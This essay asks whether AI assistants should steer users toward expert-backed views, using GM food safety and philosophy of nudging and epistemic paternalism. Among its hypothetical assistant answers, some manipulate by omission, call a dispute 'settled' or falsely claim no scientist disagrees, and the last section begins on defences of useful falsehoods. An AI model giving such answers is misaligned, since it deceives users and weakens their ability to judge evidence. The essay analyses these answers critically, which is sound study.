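# Should AI assistants steer users toward well-supported views? Evidence, paternalism and manipulation on contested questions

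## How an assistant's answer can steer

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers users' questions. It runs on a large language model, a system that developers train on a large body of text and then adjust to make its replies useful. Users ask for recipes and computer code, but they also ask about matters people disagree on, such as whether a vaccine is worth having or whether some food is dangerous. A search engine responds to such questions with a list of pages, whereas an assistant writes a single answer with its own order, length, omissions and tone of certainty.

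*Steering* means moving a user toward a view through an answer's order, emphasis, omissions or stated certainty, which can happen even when every sentence is true. The term does not imply that this is right or wrong. A *contested question* is one on which a sizeable part of the public disagrees, whether or not experts do. Whether assistants should steer users toward well-supported views on such questions is a problem in ethics and in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief. Philosophers developed much of the argument before assistants existed, for judges, teachers and scientists who address the public.

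### One question, five answers

One example is the question "Are genetically modified foods safe to eat?" Genetically modified (GM) foods, on sale since 1994, come from organisms whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory. Pew Research Center (2015) asked the American public and scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) about a range of scientific topics. The widest gap was on GM foods, which 88% of the scientists and 37% of the public called generally safe. In Pew Research Center's *Americans, Politics and Science Issues*, Republicans and Democrats gave statistically indistinguishable answers, so an assistant that answers this question is fairly unlikely to be suspected of taking a political side.

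That appears to be the latest U.S. survey of both groups on the GM question, but there are newer figures for the public. Genetic Literacy Project's *Consumers remain wary of GM foods* (2020) reports a later Pew survey in which 27% of Americans called GM foods safe, 38% called them unsafe and 33% said they did not know enough to judge. In *Consumer Food Insights*, Balagtas, Hubbell and colleagues (2026) divided their February respondents into retired and non-retired people, and 33% of one group and 39% of the other agreed that GM food is safe. Their respondents came from an opt-in online panel, so the comparison with 2015 is rough, but it gives no sign that the public has moved toward the scientists' view.

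Here are five answers that an assistant might give.

- **Answer A.** "Opinion is divided. Supporters point out that people have eaten GM food since 1994 without proven harm, and the board of the AAAS considers it no riskier than other food. Critics reply that testing has been too lax, and a European network of scientists denies that there is any consensus on safety."
- **Answer B.** "Most scientists think that the GM foods now on sale are as safe as other foods. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no substantiated difference in risk to health. That finding covers foods already on the market. Each new one needs its own tests, and some scientists want those tests to be stricter."
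- **Answer C.** "In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated difference in health risk between GM crops on sale and conventional ones. In a 2015 survey, 88% of AAAS scientists called GM food safe. More than a hundred Nobel laureates support the technology, and people have eaten its products since 1994. There have been some calls for more testing."
- **Answer D.** The same text as C, except that the last sentence gives way to "The question is settled." The assistant has information about the dispute over testing and leaves it out.
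- **Answer E.** "Yes, they are safe. No scientist disagrees."

The facts in answers A to D come from the literature. *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food*, a study of Chinese consumers, mentions the National Academies' finding and the Nobel laureates. *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, a review article, states the consensus and its limit, the need for case-by-case testing, and adds that some scientists and campaign groups want more rigorous tests. *Cornell Alliance for Science Evaluation of Consensus on Genetically Modified Food Safety* covers the dissent in answer A. It recounts that the AAAS board declared in 2012 that GM ingredients were no riskier than conventional ones, and that in 2013 the European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility issued a statement rejecting talk of a consensus, which is enough to make answer E false.

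### What each answer does to the reader's evidence

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of evidence. *First-order evidence*, such as a feeding trial or a comparison of illness rates, bears directly on the question. *Higher-order evidence* is about other evidence or how well someone has handled it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines it as evidence bearing on a believer's "rational capacities, epistemic performance, or evidential situation".

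The standard illustration comes from Christensen (2007), *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Two friends finish dinner, agree on the tip and work out in their heads what each owes. They are equally good at this and have equally good records, yet they get different sums. The figures on the bill are first-order evidence. The friend's different answer suggests that one of the two has made a mistake, though it adds nothing about the prices of the dishes. Neither has a special reason to think the mistake was the other's, so Christensen thinks each should become less confident until they have checked. *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* points out that if the sums had matched, each diner would have had more reason to trust the result.

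A reader who asks about GM food mostly needs higher-order evidence, such as how far scientists agree, since few people can assess a toxicology study. Readers also tend to have a poor estimate of that agreement. In the experiment in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, participants who had not yet read any message about GM food put agreement among food scientists at between 57% and 64%, on average. In Pew's 2015 survey, 67% of adults said that scientists lacked a clear understanding of the health effects of GM crops.

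Answer A leaves that estimate roughly unchanged, or may lower it. None of its sentences is false, but giving two camps equal space makes them look similar in size, and the answer includes nothing to correct that impression. Giving two views equal space when the evidence for them is very unequal is called *false balance*.

A reader of answer B learns that most scientists accept the finding (a piece of higher-order evidence), roughly what their view rests on, and that the finding applies to foods now on the market. A reader who distrusts the National Academies therefore knows what to discount, and one who cares about a new product knows that the consensus does not yet cover it. Answer B also steers the reader by opening with the majority view, but the reader can see why that view comes first.

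Answer C is harder to assess, because what a set of true statements supports depends on how the writer chose them. Suppose ten good studies exist on a question, and a reader wonders whether eight of them favour the majority view or only five. An answer describes three of the studies, all favourable. If the writer picked them at random, they are decent evidence for eight, because the chance of picking three favourable studies is 56 in 120 (about 47%) if eight of the ten are favourable and 10 in 120 (about 8%) if five are. If the writer looked only for favourable studies, three would have been available in either case, so the answer doesn't help the reader tell which is right. A reader who wrongly assumes the writer picked the studies at random will be more confident than the answer warrants.

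This applies to C only in part. The 88% figure and the National Academies' review each summarize a large body of opinion or research, so citing them is different from citing three selected studies. Citing the Nobel laureates is closer to that, because C counts only supporters. The phrase "some calls for more testing" is accurate but leaves out who made the calls and that scientists were among them. A reader of C probably ends up with a true belief but a somewhat exaggerated idea of how one-sided the evidence is.

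D omits the one cue that might have prompted the reader to ask a further question. The word "settled" is higher-order evidence because it implies that more inquiry would not change the answer. That may be nearly right for the comparison between foods now on sale and conventional food, but the reader has no way of knowing that it does not extend to the testing of new products.

Answer E gives false higher-order evidence. Its reader may well end up with a true belief about food, but they will also have a false belief about scientists. The first article they read by a dissenting scientist will give them reason to doubt both.

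### Nudges, paternalism, manipulation and lies

The debate about these answers uses several terms that come from elsewhere.

*Salience* is how readily something in an answer draws the user's attention. The first sentence is salient, and so is a number among words. A *nudge* is a change in how options or claims are presented that predictably shifts choices or beliefs without removing any option. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in 2008. One example is a workplace pension that enrols employees unless they opt out. Moving the consensus to the top of an answer is also a nudge, because the user can still read on, ask again or look elsewhere.

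*Epistemic paternalism* means interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, to improve what they believe or know. The philosopher Alvin Goldman opened the discussion in 1991 with the case of a judge who withholds evidence from jurors. The evidence may be relevant, but the judge withholds it because the jurors are likely to give it too much weight and so reach the truth less often than they would without it.

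Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, argues that a definition of epistemic paternalism limited to withholding evidence would be too narrow. She describes a teacher who presents two theories, emphasises the value of simplicity and never mentions explanatory power, so that the class favours the simpler theory. The students have all the first-order evidence, but the teacher has changed how they weigh it. Jackson also includes control over the order in which people receive evidence, and cites research on patients whose choice of treatment may depend on what they read first. On this broader account, C is a candidate for epistemic paternalism even though it contains the main points on both sides.

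Jackson narrows the definition again, since otherwise a neighbour who chats about his day would meet it. The interference must be intentional and significant. Jackson doesn't settle what counts as significant or as consent, and both matter for assistants. A user who types "just tell me what most scientists think" has plausibly agreed to something like B. A user who asks an open question has agreed to receive an answer, but less clearly to one designed to persuade them. Motive also matters, and Jackson doubts that people often interfere purely for the sake of another's beliefs, because even the judge mainly wants the guilty convicted and the innocent freed.

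*Manipulation* is influence that is wrong because of how it works on a person, for example by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. Accounts differ on the details, and these differences affect which answers count as manipulation. Jackson uses "epistemic manipulation" for sharing certain facts while purposely leaving others out, which fits D and perhaps C. Someone who thinks manipulation requires bypassing a person's reason would first want to know how readers process an answer like C.

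The term *noble lie* comes from Plato's *Republic*. Socrates proposes that the citizens of the ideal city should believe a false myth that the earth gave birth to them all, and that a god mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule, silver into those of their helpers, and iron or bronze into those of farmers and craftsmen. The myth is meant to make people loyal to the city and content with their place in it. The term now covers any falsehood told to people for their own good or the community's. Answer E is a small noble lie if its purpose is to get people to trust safe food. Answer D contains no outright falsehood about food or any scientist, though "settled" comes close to one.

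### Three kinds of contested question

Contested questions come in at least three kinds, so it would be a mistake to choose one of the five answers and apply it to every controversy.

- **Experts agree and the public does not.** Whether the GM foods now on sale carry more risk to health than conventional foods belongs here.
- **Experts disagree.** One example is whether glyphosate, a herbicide that many GM crops are engineered to survive, causes cancer. The World Health Organization has classified it as a probable carcinogen, as LaMotte (2026), in *Majority of Americans say government is not protecting them from toxic chemicals*, reports for CNN, while regulators in the United States and the European Union have not adopted that classification.
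- **The question turns on values.** In a survey of Taiwanese adults, *Genetically modified organisms and sustainable development goals*, about 42% agreed that GM organisms "violate the laws of nature" and 11% disagreed. No feeding trial could settle that.

A single question often covers several concerns. *The state of the ‘GMO’ debate* lists food safety, pesticide use, corporate control of seeds and the welfare of small farmers among the most common worries about GM crops. A user who asks whether GM food is "safe" may have any of them in mind.

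Even the narrow question involves a value judgment, because calling something safe means judging its risks acceptable. Two Pew Research Center surveys hint at this. When Pew asked in 2015 whether GM foods were generally safe or unsafe, 57% said unsafe. For *The New Food Fights* (2016), Pew asked how GM foods compare with other foods for health, and 39% called them worse while 48% saw no difference. Because these were separate surveys, the wording may not explain the whole change. But a person can consistently believe that GM food is no worse than other food and still decline to call it safe.

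The 88% figure is evidence on only one part of the question, the health risk of foods on sale, and B limits its claim to that risk. An answer that opened with the same figure and went on to recommend GM farming would make its conclusions about pesticides and seed companies seem to have scientific backing, although the scientists were not asked about those issues.

### Why some emphasis is unavoidable

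An assistant can't avoid the problem by giving an answer with no emphasis, because something has to come first. A developer could randomise the order, which would remove any consistent push across millions of users, but each user would still read one version. Equal length fails for the same reason A does. To make length proportional to expert opinion, a developer would have to decide whether to count scientists, studies or only the good studies, and any such count favours somebody. Declining to answer doesn't help either, because users keep the beliefs they arrived with, which in this case probably include the belief that scientists are far more divided than they are.

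An assistant must emphasise something, so emphasis alone is no grounds for complaint. People can still object to what it emphasises, even when that is the well-supported view, just as they can object to an unfair wage although an employer has to pay some wage. One emphasis can match the weight of the evidence better than another, be easier for the reader to notice and correct, or serve the reader's interests rather than somebody else's.

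The argument is also narrower than it seems. It applies to A, B and C because order, selection and tone are unavoidable. But an assistant doesn't have to leave out a dispute it has information about and call the matter settled, as in D, or assert the falsehood in E.

An assistant cannot avoid emphasizing some positions over others, and there are four views on how it should use that emphasis. The first is that steering gives users evidence. Readers reasonably treat prominence as a recommendation, as the philosopher Neil Levy argues about nudges in general, so putting the well-supported view first informs them. The second is that steering is paternalism, because it interferes with users without their agreement, but that it can be justified when it reliably brings them closer to the truth and reduces their independence only slightly. The third is that steering is manipulation, which wrongs users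 by exploiting the way they read, even if they end up with a true belief. The fourth is that an assistant should present the positions, with the support for each, and let the user decide.

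## The view that steering gives users evidence

The case that steering informs people comes mostly from the philosopher Neil Levy, who developed it in two articles and the book *Bad Beliefs* (2022). He had ballot papers, pension forms and news reports in mind, not AI assistants.

Critics say that nudges bypass people's reasoning. Thaler and Sunstein usually accept this and reply that something will always influence people in that way, so it may as well be something helpful. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), Levy rejects the shared premise. He thinks that well-designed nudges give people reasons, and that people who respond to them are reasoning.

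### From a friend's vote to a default setting

Levy starts from how much people depend on one another for what they know. Hardly anyone can check for themselves whether the climate is changing or which tax rate raises the most revenue. If a voter knows nothing about the candidates but has a well-informed and compassionate friend who is voting Green, the friend's choice gives the voter some reason to think the Green candidate has good policies.

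Levy holds that people defer in this way with some skill. They give more weight to widely held views and to people with a record of success, and less to people with a motive to deceive. They disregard the majority when experts disagree with it on a technical question. He also claims that a non-expert who tries to settle a technical question from the first-order evidence risks losing knowledge, because deference is generally more reliable.

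Next he argues that people can recommend something without saying so. His main example is the ballot-order effect, the small advantage that candidates gain from being near the top of the ballot. Levy points out that order usually carries information, though psychologists and philosophers often cite the effect as proof that people respond to irrelevant cues. A news broadcast opens with the most important story, and someone who lists their ten favourite restaurants in a town will probably start with the ones they like best. A voter who can't choose between two candidates may therefore treat the higher place as a recommendation. The effect matters only among voters who find the choice difficult, which fits this reading.

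The order of names is usually alphabetical or decided by a draw, so being listed first is no evidence of a candidate's merit. Levy accepts this, and claims that a habit of following recommendations, which serves people well elsewhere, misleads them in the polling booth. He also accepts that this habit is only part of the explanation. In Australia, where voting is compulsory and voters must number every candidate, some number them from top to bottom because it is easy or as a protest.

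Levy argues that defaults work similarly. An employee who sees that the standard pension contribution is 8% can infer that somebody thought 8% sensible for most people. Levy sees the same pattern in an experiment by Aberegg, Haponik and Terry (2005) on lung specialists. When the researchers described a patient and asked whether to order a CT scan, 54% of the specialists said yes. Others learned that a scan had been ordered but not yet done, and 71% of them let the order stand. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, since the symptoms were the same. Levy replies that another doctor's decision to order a scan is evidence that the patient needs one. The results fit both explanations, a problem that recurs throughout this debate.

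A recommendation is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that someone else's evidence supports a conclusion. If the order of options and the choice of default are recommendations, improving them gives people better evidence. Levy asks how that could be paternalistic, and writes that declining to nudge is instead "disrespectfully refusing to ensure that people are given reliable evidence".

In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy (2017) had already applied the idea to factual beliefs. He discusses experiments in which the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler corrected myths about President Obama's policies. The corrections worked on conservatives when they came from a conservative think tank and a conservative news channel. When both sources were liberal, conservatives' attitudes toward Obama became more negative. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found that Republicans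 who corrected myths about Obama's health reform persuaded both liberals and conservatives.

Levy defends choosing a messenger to suit the audience, which can look like a trick because the facts are the same whoever reports them. He argues that people are right to care about the source. A Republican who defends a Democratic policy against a myth is speaking against their own interest, and probably needed strong evidence before doing so. Levy calls such interventions *nudges to reason*, meaning nudges that make people more responsive to genuine evidence. In his view, a mental process is part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation, even if the person doesn't notice it and would disown it if asked. A process that evolved to raise many false alarms, because missing a real danger was so harmful, fails this test because it doesn't track the truth, and Levy does not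 defend nudges that rely on it.

### Recommending openly and by implication

Answer B, on GM food, fits this argument well, because the recommendation and the grounds for it are both on the page.

Answer C contains some of the same evidence, including the 88% survey figure. But readers have to infer how strong the agreement is, and how little the dissent matters, from the supporters it lists and its brief mention of critics at the end. Levy would probably say that a reader who draws the obvious conclusion has reasoned well. Readers take prominence as a sign of importance, and the conclusion is close to right about the health risk of foods now on sale.

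Extending the argument to C raises two difficulties. The first is that the reader may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the writer put the safety claim first because of the survey. A reader who reads the 88% figure, and then treats the order as further evidence that a knowledgeable person accepts the claim, gives the survey extra weight. In B the writer also puts the consensus first, but explains why in the opening words.

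The other difficulty is transparency. In his *Response to Commentators* on *Bad Beliefs*, Levy reports that Rie Iizuka and Chie Kobayashi argue that a nudge respects autonomy only if people can see what it is for, since otherwise they can't easily resist it or judge whether it serves their own idea of the good. Levy replies that openness is often good in any recommendation, that nudges raise no special problem here, and that the context usually makes the purpose clear. Employees understand that a pension default is meant to balance income now against income in retirement. It is less obvious that a reader of C understands why the critics got one short sentence, since the writer may have thought they were few, thought they were wrong, or run out of space.

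### What happens when people learn that scientists agree

Psychologists have run many experiments on messages that resemble B's opening sentence. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 of them, on climate change, GM food and vaccination. On average, reading about the consensus raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and their belief in the facts by 0.12. The first effect would move a person in the middle of the group past about 21% of the others, and the second would move them past about 5%.

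The largest international test gave similar results. Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people through online convenience samples. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, others also read that scientists agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither. The 97% message alone reduced misperceptions of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, but it raised beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the measure, and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding the statement about a crisis made no further difference. Both messages worked better on people who had not seen the information before and on those who had underestimated the agreement, including people on the political right and people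 with less trust in climate scientists.

As Levy would predict, news of the consensus mattered most to people who hadn't known about it. The small effect on belief is harder to interpret. People who fully trusted the scientists would presumably change their beliefs more once they learned how many agreed. But many participants may have already accepted climate change, so their belief couldn't rise much, and others may have doubted the figure or the scientists. A modest shift is compatible with both careful reasoning and inattention.

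These experiments support B more than C, because they tested how people respond to a statement of the consensus, not whether people infer a consensus from the order and length of what they read. If a single plain statement moves beliefs by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a developer who wanted a much larger effect from one answer would probably need something other than information about the consensus.

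### Deceiving people through their own good reasoning

Keeling (2017), in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, accepts for the sake of argument that nudges to reason engage people's reasoning, but denies that this makes them respectful. He imagines a choice between options A and B with exactly two relevant pieces of evidence. Someone who knew either piece alone would have overriding reasons to choose A, but someone who knew both would have decisive reasons to choose B. An adviser who shares only one piece gets the person to choose A by relying on the person's reasoning. Keeling calls this deception and thinks it fails to respect the person as someone who acts on reasons.

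Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, agrees that this would be wrong but denies that it counts against nudges in particular, because people can deceive with arguments too. Someone who objects to nudging has to show that it is worse than other ways of changing minds, not just that it carries a risk they all share.

The reply seems right as a defence of nudges in general, but it doesn't show that any particular answer is acceptable. C appeals to the reader's reasoning, but it could still deceive. Keeling's example is unusually clear-cut because the missing evidence reverses the decision. Every short answer leaves out something relevant, so a more usable test is whether the missing fact would change what a reasonable reader concludes. Learning that some of the calls for more testing come from scientists would probably not lead a reader of C to think GM food riskier than other food. It might well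 make them less sure about the next GM product, so the omission is a fault in C, though a milder one than in Keeling's example.

Keeling's second example is a law that requires a newspaper with one political outlook to print some arguments for the opposite one, to make its readers more receptive to other evidence. He objects that the law treats readers as unable to choose their own sources. Even if many readers never weighed up their choice of newspaper, he argues, respect means treating them as if they had. Levy thinks such a law is not deceptive if it is public, and not coercive because readers may skip the articles. A developer who made an assistant include the scientific consensus in its answers would be doing something similar, except that the user has asked the question. Telling people who ask about food safety what most scientists think does not seem disrespectful.

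A related worry is that a designer can rely on people's good reasoning to lead them to the designer's own ends. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) connects this worry with manipulation.

### What prominence tells the reader

Levy's argument needs prominence to mean something fairly definite. Catarina Dutilh Novaes, as Levy reports her, raises two doubts about that.

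Her first is about the term "higher-order evidence", which Levy uses more widely than most philosophers do. In Christensen's restaurant case, the friend's different sum gives the diner a reason to suspect an error in their own arithmetic. A voter who follows a friend's advice may have no evidence about the candidates at all, so there is nothing for the advice to be "higher" than. Levy concedes that his usage needs a defence. He argues that someone who recommends a restaurant provides evidence that *their* evidence supports thinking it good, so the advice is still evidence about evidence, though the evidence is another person's. The dispute is partly over a word, but Levy's defence matters for assistants because it commits him to the claim that behind every recommendation there is someone who has evidence.

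Her second doubt is about salience. People draw attention to things to criticise them as well as to recommend them. A newspaper that puts a politician on the front page may be exposing a scandal. Prominence by itself indicates that something is important, and the reader has to work out from other signs whether that is because it is true, false or dangerous. Levy admits that the book has a gap here.

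The gap is a practical problem for anyone who writes answers to contested questions. If an answer opens with the claim that GM food causes cancer and then refutes it over three paragraphs, the false claim is the most prominent part. A careful reader will understand, but someone who skims may remember mainly that GM food is somehow linked to cancer.

Dutilh Novaes also worries that the people who pass on a view may not be independent of one another, and that someone may have tampered with the information around them. If ten friends recommend a restaurant because they all read the same review, a diner has only one opinion to go on. Levy thinks this happens less than people suppose, because listeners judge whether a claim is plausible and whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning before they pass it on, so each person adds a little checking of their own.

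### Whether people respond to reasons or to cues

In Levy's account, Stephen Gadsby argues that some of the mechanisms involved are arational, meaning that they don't respond to reasons. One piece of evidence is the *illusory truth effect*, in which people become more confident in a claim after hearing it repeated. Older experiments also provide evidence. In one, participants learned the supposed meanings of invented words and then learned whether each meaning was true or false. Interrupting them made them more likely to remember false meanings as true, but not true meanings as false, which suggests that people accept a claim first and reject it only with further effort. In another, participants learned that some feedback on a person's performance had been fixed in advance, but continued to give it weight.

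Levy has little confidence in the older studies, which had small samples and were done before psychologists registered their methods in advance. He takes the illusory truth effect more seriously because other researchers have reproduced it, but he thinks it is fairly rational. A claim that many sources make is more likely to be true, and familiarity is a rough guide to how many sources have made it. That defence is weaker when the repetition comes from one source, as when an assistant states the same conclusion at the start, middle and end of an answer.

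Gadsby also proposes randomising defaults, which could provide a cleaner test than any of the studies above. People who know that a computer picked the default at random know that it isn't a recommendation. If they stop favouring it, they had been treating it as one, as Levy thinks. If they favour it as much as ever, the effect has another cause, such as inertia. Levy expects the information to weaken the effect, but leaves open whether it should remove it entirely. He predicts that people will be discerning when the matter is relevant to them. The same test would be easy to run on an assistant's answers, by telling half the readers that the order of the positions is random and seeing whether the first one still gains support.

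### When the authorities are wrong

Dan Williams objects that, on Levy's view of deference, if a society's respected authorities teach that one race is superior and nearly everyone agrees, an ordinary person there is rational to believe it. The view also makes dissenters look irrational, and Williams gives the example of Mary Wollstonecraft, who rejected the consensus among educated people of her time that women were intellectually inferior to men.

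Levy accepts the first consequence. He says oppression tends to produce evidence in its own favour, because people deprived of education will often seem less able, and those who benefit from their oppression seldom hear from anyone who would tell them otherwise. He doesn't think Wollstonecraft was irrational, because her unusual circumstances gave her better grounds than most women had for discounting what educated people believed.

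Even if readers would be rational to follow an assistant's answer, the assistant may be wrong to give it. An assistant in Wollstonecraft's England that led with educated opinion on women would have given readers a false answer that they had reason to trust. The case for steering toward expert opinion therefore also requires that experts on the question are likely to be right. There are good grounds for believing this about the health risks of GM foods on sale, but there may be none on questions where the "experts" are mostly people with social standing.

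Levy's reply to Williams also sets a condition on deference that counts against some ways of steering. He says that people who defer sensibly stay alert to dissent from trustworthy experts, and that they should become less confident when it appears. Readers can do that only if they can see the dissent. Answer B mentions that some scientists want stricter tests, so its readers can defer to the majority and still notice if the minority grows. Answer D omits the dispute and presents the question as settled, which makes its readers less able to defer in the way Levy defends.

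### A rival definition

Piedrahita and Vermaire (2025), in *Nudging for judging that p*, define nudges in a way that rules out Levy's position from the start. On their definition, one person nudges another toward a belief when three conditions hold:

1. The first person changes the other's circumstances in a way that makes the belief more likely.
2. The other person keeps rational control over the belief, which excludes hypnosis and brainwashing.
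3. The strength of the reasons provided does not explain the effect.

The third condition matters most. Earlier definitions identified nudges by the quick, effortless thinking they were supposed to trigger. But someone who sees a friend holding a new phone believes at once that the friend has a new phone, and that belief is as rational as any. Piedrahita and Vermaire conclude that speed is the wrong test. They accept much of Levy's case, including his point that intuitive thinking often responds to reasons, and they agree that a nudge may supply some reason. For example, a well-loved actor's willingness to read the script of a campaign advertisement is slight evidence that the script is true. But the campaign hires him because his voice and famous roles will move viewers much further than that evidence warrants.

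The disagreement with Levy is thus about proportion, since he claims that people typically respond to nudges about as strongly as the reasons justify. Piedrahita and Vermaire reply that if defaults were merely recommendations, they should work no better than open recommendations. Yet opt-out schemes for organ donation have raised enrolment more than official appeals, and far more households end up on green-energy contracts when those are the default than when the supplier asks them to opt in.

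This is a good argument about defaults, but it applies only partly to beliefs. A default enrols people who do nothing, so it can change what happens to them without changing what they think. Piedrahita and Vermaire themselves say that opt-out donation plausibly works this way. Someone who asks about GM food doesn't acquire a belief by doing nothing. The closest equivalent is to stop reading after the first paragraph, and the effect of order then depends on what that paragraph contains. Someone who reads only the opening of B still learns what most scientists think.

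On this definition, B would hardly count as a nudge if readers changed their views about as much as a report of expert agreement should change them. C might count as one to the extent that the list of supporters sways readers more than its value as evidence justifies. Nobody can tell from the text alone, because the definition depends on how much readers change their views.

Piedrahita and Vermaire do think some nudges are good. They call a nudge "enabling" when it removes a distraction that would have kept a person from appreciating reasons they already had, for example by moving a frightening but irrelevant photograph away from a report on food safety. They are less favorable toward nudges that only lead people to true beliefs. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* (2021), Thomas Grundmann holds that nudging is not giving reasons, at least in what he calls brute cases. He describes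 a reporter named Alicia who persuades a politician's loyal supporters that the politician is guilty of murder, which he is, partly by printing unflattering photographs of him. Grundmann allows that, on certain theories of knowledge, the supporters could come to know of his guilt, because Alicia uses such methods only to promote the truth. Piedrahita and Vermaire find this hard to believe, since the supporters' belief rests on how the man looks.

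### Whose evidence does a model's emphasis reflect?

When a friend lists one restaurant first, the order is worth following because it reflects meals the friend has eaten. The argument applies to assistants only if a language model's emphasis is similarly linked to evidence about the question.

The emphasis could have several causes. The model may put the safety of GM food first because scientists' conclusions dominate the text it learned from, in which case the order partly reflects their evidence. If it does so because people who rated draft answers during training preferred a confident opening, the order reflects their taste. The developer may also have trained it to lead with the consensus on scientific questions, in which case the order reflects company policy. Or the user's wording may have influenced the answer. All of these can affect the same sentence, and the user can't see which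 ones did.

How strongly an assistant's emphasis indicates expert agreement depends on how much more often the assistant uses it when experts agree than when they don't. Suppose an assistant opens with a confident statement of a view in 90% of the cases where experts agree on that view and in 30% of the cases where they don't. A user who began with even odds that experts agree should now put the probability at 75%. If the assistant opens that way in 90% of cases whether or not experts agree, because raters liked the style, the user should stay at 50%. The two assistants could give identical answers about GM food. Researchers have begun to measure how models lean and how often their confidence is justified, but a user in the middle of a conversation rarely has those figures.

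It is also unclear whether the emphasis is testimony. Levy treats nudges as implicit testimony. On his account, they work through communication, because people highlight options they think are good and others recognise that they are doing so. A language model may have no communicative intentions for the user to recognise. If so, the user is like a voter who takes the order of names on a ballot paper as a recommendation when it was decided by a draw.

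The argument could be defended by treating the model as an instrument. A thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature even though the thermometer has no intentions. But people trust thermometers because someone has tested them, so on this version the value of the assistant's emphasis as evidence depends entirely on the assistant's track record. This version also loses part of what made Levy's view attractive, the idea that a person who nudges well is giving another person reasons.

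Another way is to treat the developer as the speaker. An employer who sets a pension default recommends a rate of saving to employees the employer may never meet, and a developer who trains an assistant to lead with the scientific consensus could be said to recommend that consensus. This is plausible where the developer has a public policy, because users who know the policy can interpret the order in which the assistant presents views as they would the order of stories in a news broadcast. It is less plausible for the many small details of wording that nobody at the company chose or foresaw.

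Even then, users have fewer ways to judge the source than Levy's account assumes. The conservatives in Nyhan and Reifler's experiments could tell a conservative think tank from a liberal one and adjust their trust. A Republican who defends a Democratic policy visibly loses something by doing so. An assistant loses nothing comparable when it reports a finding, and its tone may be the same whether the evidence is strong or weak. Levy's answer to the problem of echoes is also weaker here, because three friends who each asked the same assistant about GM food may sound like three sources when they are all repeating one, unless they checked what they read.

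Answer B relies on these signals less than C does. It mentions the US National Academies' 2016 review of the evidence, which a user who doubts the assistant can read, whatever the model's emphasis reflects.

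## The view that steering is paternalism but can be justified

Levy thinks that a good nudge gives people reasons and so isn't paternalistic. Other philosophers think that steering often does interfere with people's inquiry, but that interference is sometimes right. Their model is the courtroom, where Goldman's judge withholds relevant evidence from jurors so that they are more likely to reach the right verdict. This breaks a rule that seems obvious, that someone who controls the evidence for another person's decision should hand over everything relevant if doing so takes almost no effort. Jackson mentions some of Goldman's examples from outside the courts, including health classes that teach children about the harms of drugs without giving dealers a chance to reply, and government action against deceptive advertising.

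### When interference is justified

Goldman's defence works only if the interference makes people more likely to believe the truth about the question they are considering, and if there are good grounds for regarding whoever controls the evidence as an expert.

*Epistemic Paternalism* (Ahlstrom-Vij 2013) argues that the help can't be optional because people are prone to bias and also overestimate how well they reason. They can see why others need advice and reasoning aids, but tend not to see that they need them too. If a developer offered a setting called "put the scientific consensus first", the users who switched it on would probably be those who needed it least.

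Ahlstrom-Vij's argument shows at most that interference isn't always wrong, so he also has to explain when it is right. Pang (2024), in *Epistemic Paternalism and Political Normative Epistemology*, a master's thesis, summarises his two conditions:

1. The epistemic reasons for interfering do not conflict with the moral ones.
2. There is evidence that the interference is highly likely to improve what people believe or know.

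Pang notes that Ahlstrom-Vij originally worded the second condition more strictly, requiring the interference to benefit everyone it affects. The difference matters for an assistant with millions of users. Someone who thinks that only 60% of food scientists accept the safety of GM food will probably move closer to the truth after reading answer C. Someone who already thinks that no scientist doubts it will find nothing in C to correct the mistake, and D will confirm it. Under the strict wording, neither answer meets the condition unless the assistant knows who is reading.

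Consent is also harder to judge than the courtroom case suggests. Ahlstrom-Vij gives the example of clinical trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments at random instead of using their own judgment. Pang objects that the researchers agree to this as part of the method, so nobody is interfering with them against their will. Users consent in a similar way if they pick an assistant because its developer has promised to lead with expert opinion, but not if they have never heard of the policy.

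### Controlling evidence and influencing its weight

Jackson distinguishes between controlling what evidence people have and influencing how they weigh it. C mostly influences how people weigh the evidence, through its order and proportions, though it also leaves out who wants more testing. D does both, because it withholds the dispute and calls the question settled.

The distinction matters because Jackson thinks nudges may be one of the few kinds of epistemic paternalism that are easy to defend, since information has to come in some order. That defence applies to the order of C but not to the omission in D, which makes D only four words shorter.

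B also comes closer than D to meeting Ahlstrom-Vij's demand for evidence. The experiments on consensus messages give a developer some support for B, but they did not test whether leaving out a dispute, as D does, improves anyone's beliefs.

Interfering with someone's inquiry can give them a true belief without making them better at inquiry. Fratantonio, in *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?*, imagines a girl named Jenny who believes whatever she reads, including fantasy novels. Her parents remove every book except the histories. Jenny then learns when the Second World War ended, and she believes it on good evidence, but she still can't tell a history from a novel. Similarly, a reader of D has the right belief about GM food on sale but is no better at judging the next claim that something is "settled". Fratantonio is more hopeful about nudges than about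 limiting people's evidence.

### The defence of useful falsehoods

Goldman's judge withholds evidence but doesn't say anything false. In 2018 the philosopher Stephen John went further, arguing that norms such as honesty and openness may not apply when scientists address the public on subjects like climate change. Lepoutre's *Educational Falsehoods* (2025) builds on John's suggestion and tries to specify when experts may mislead people to teach them something.

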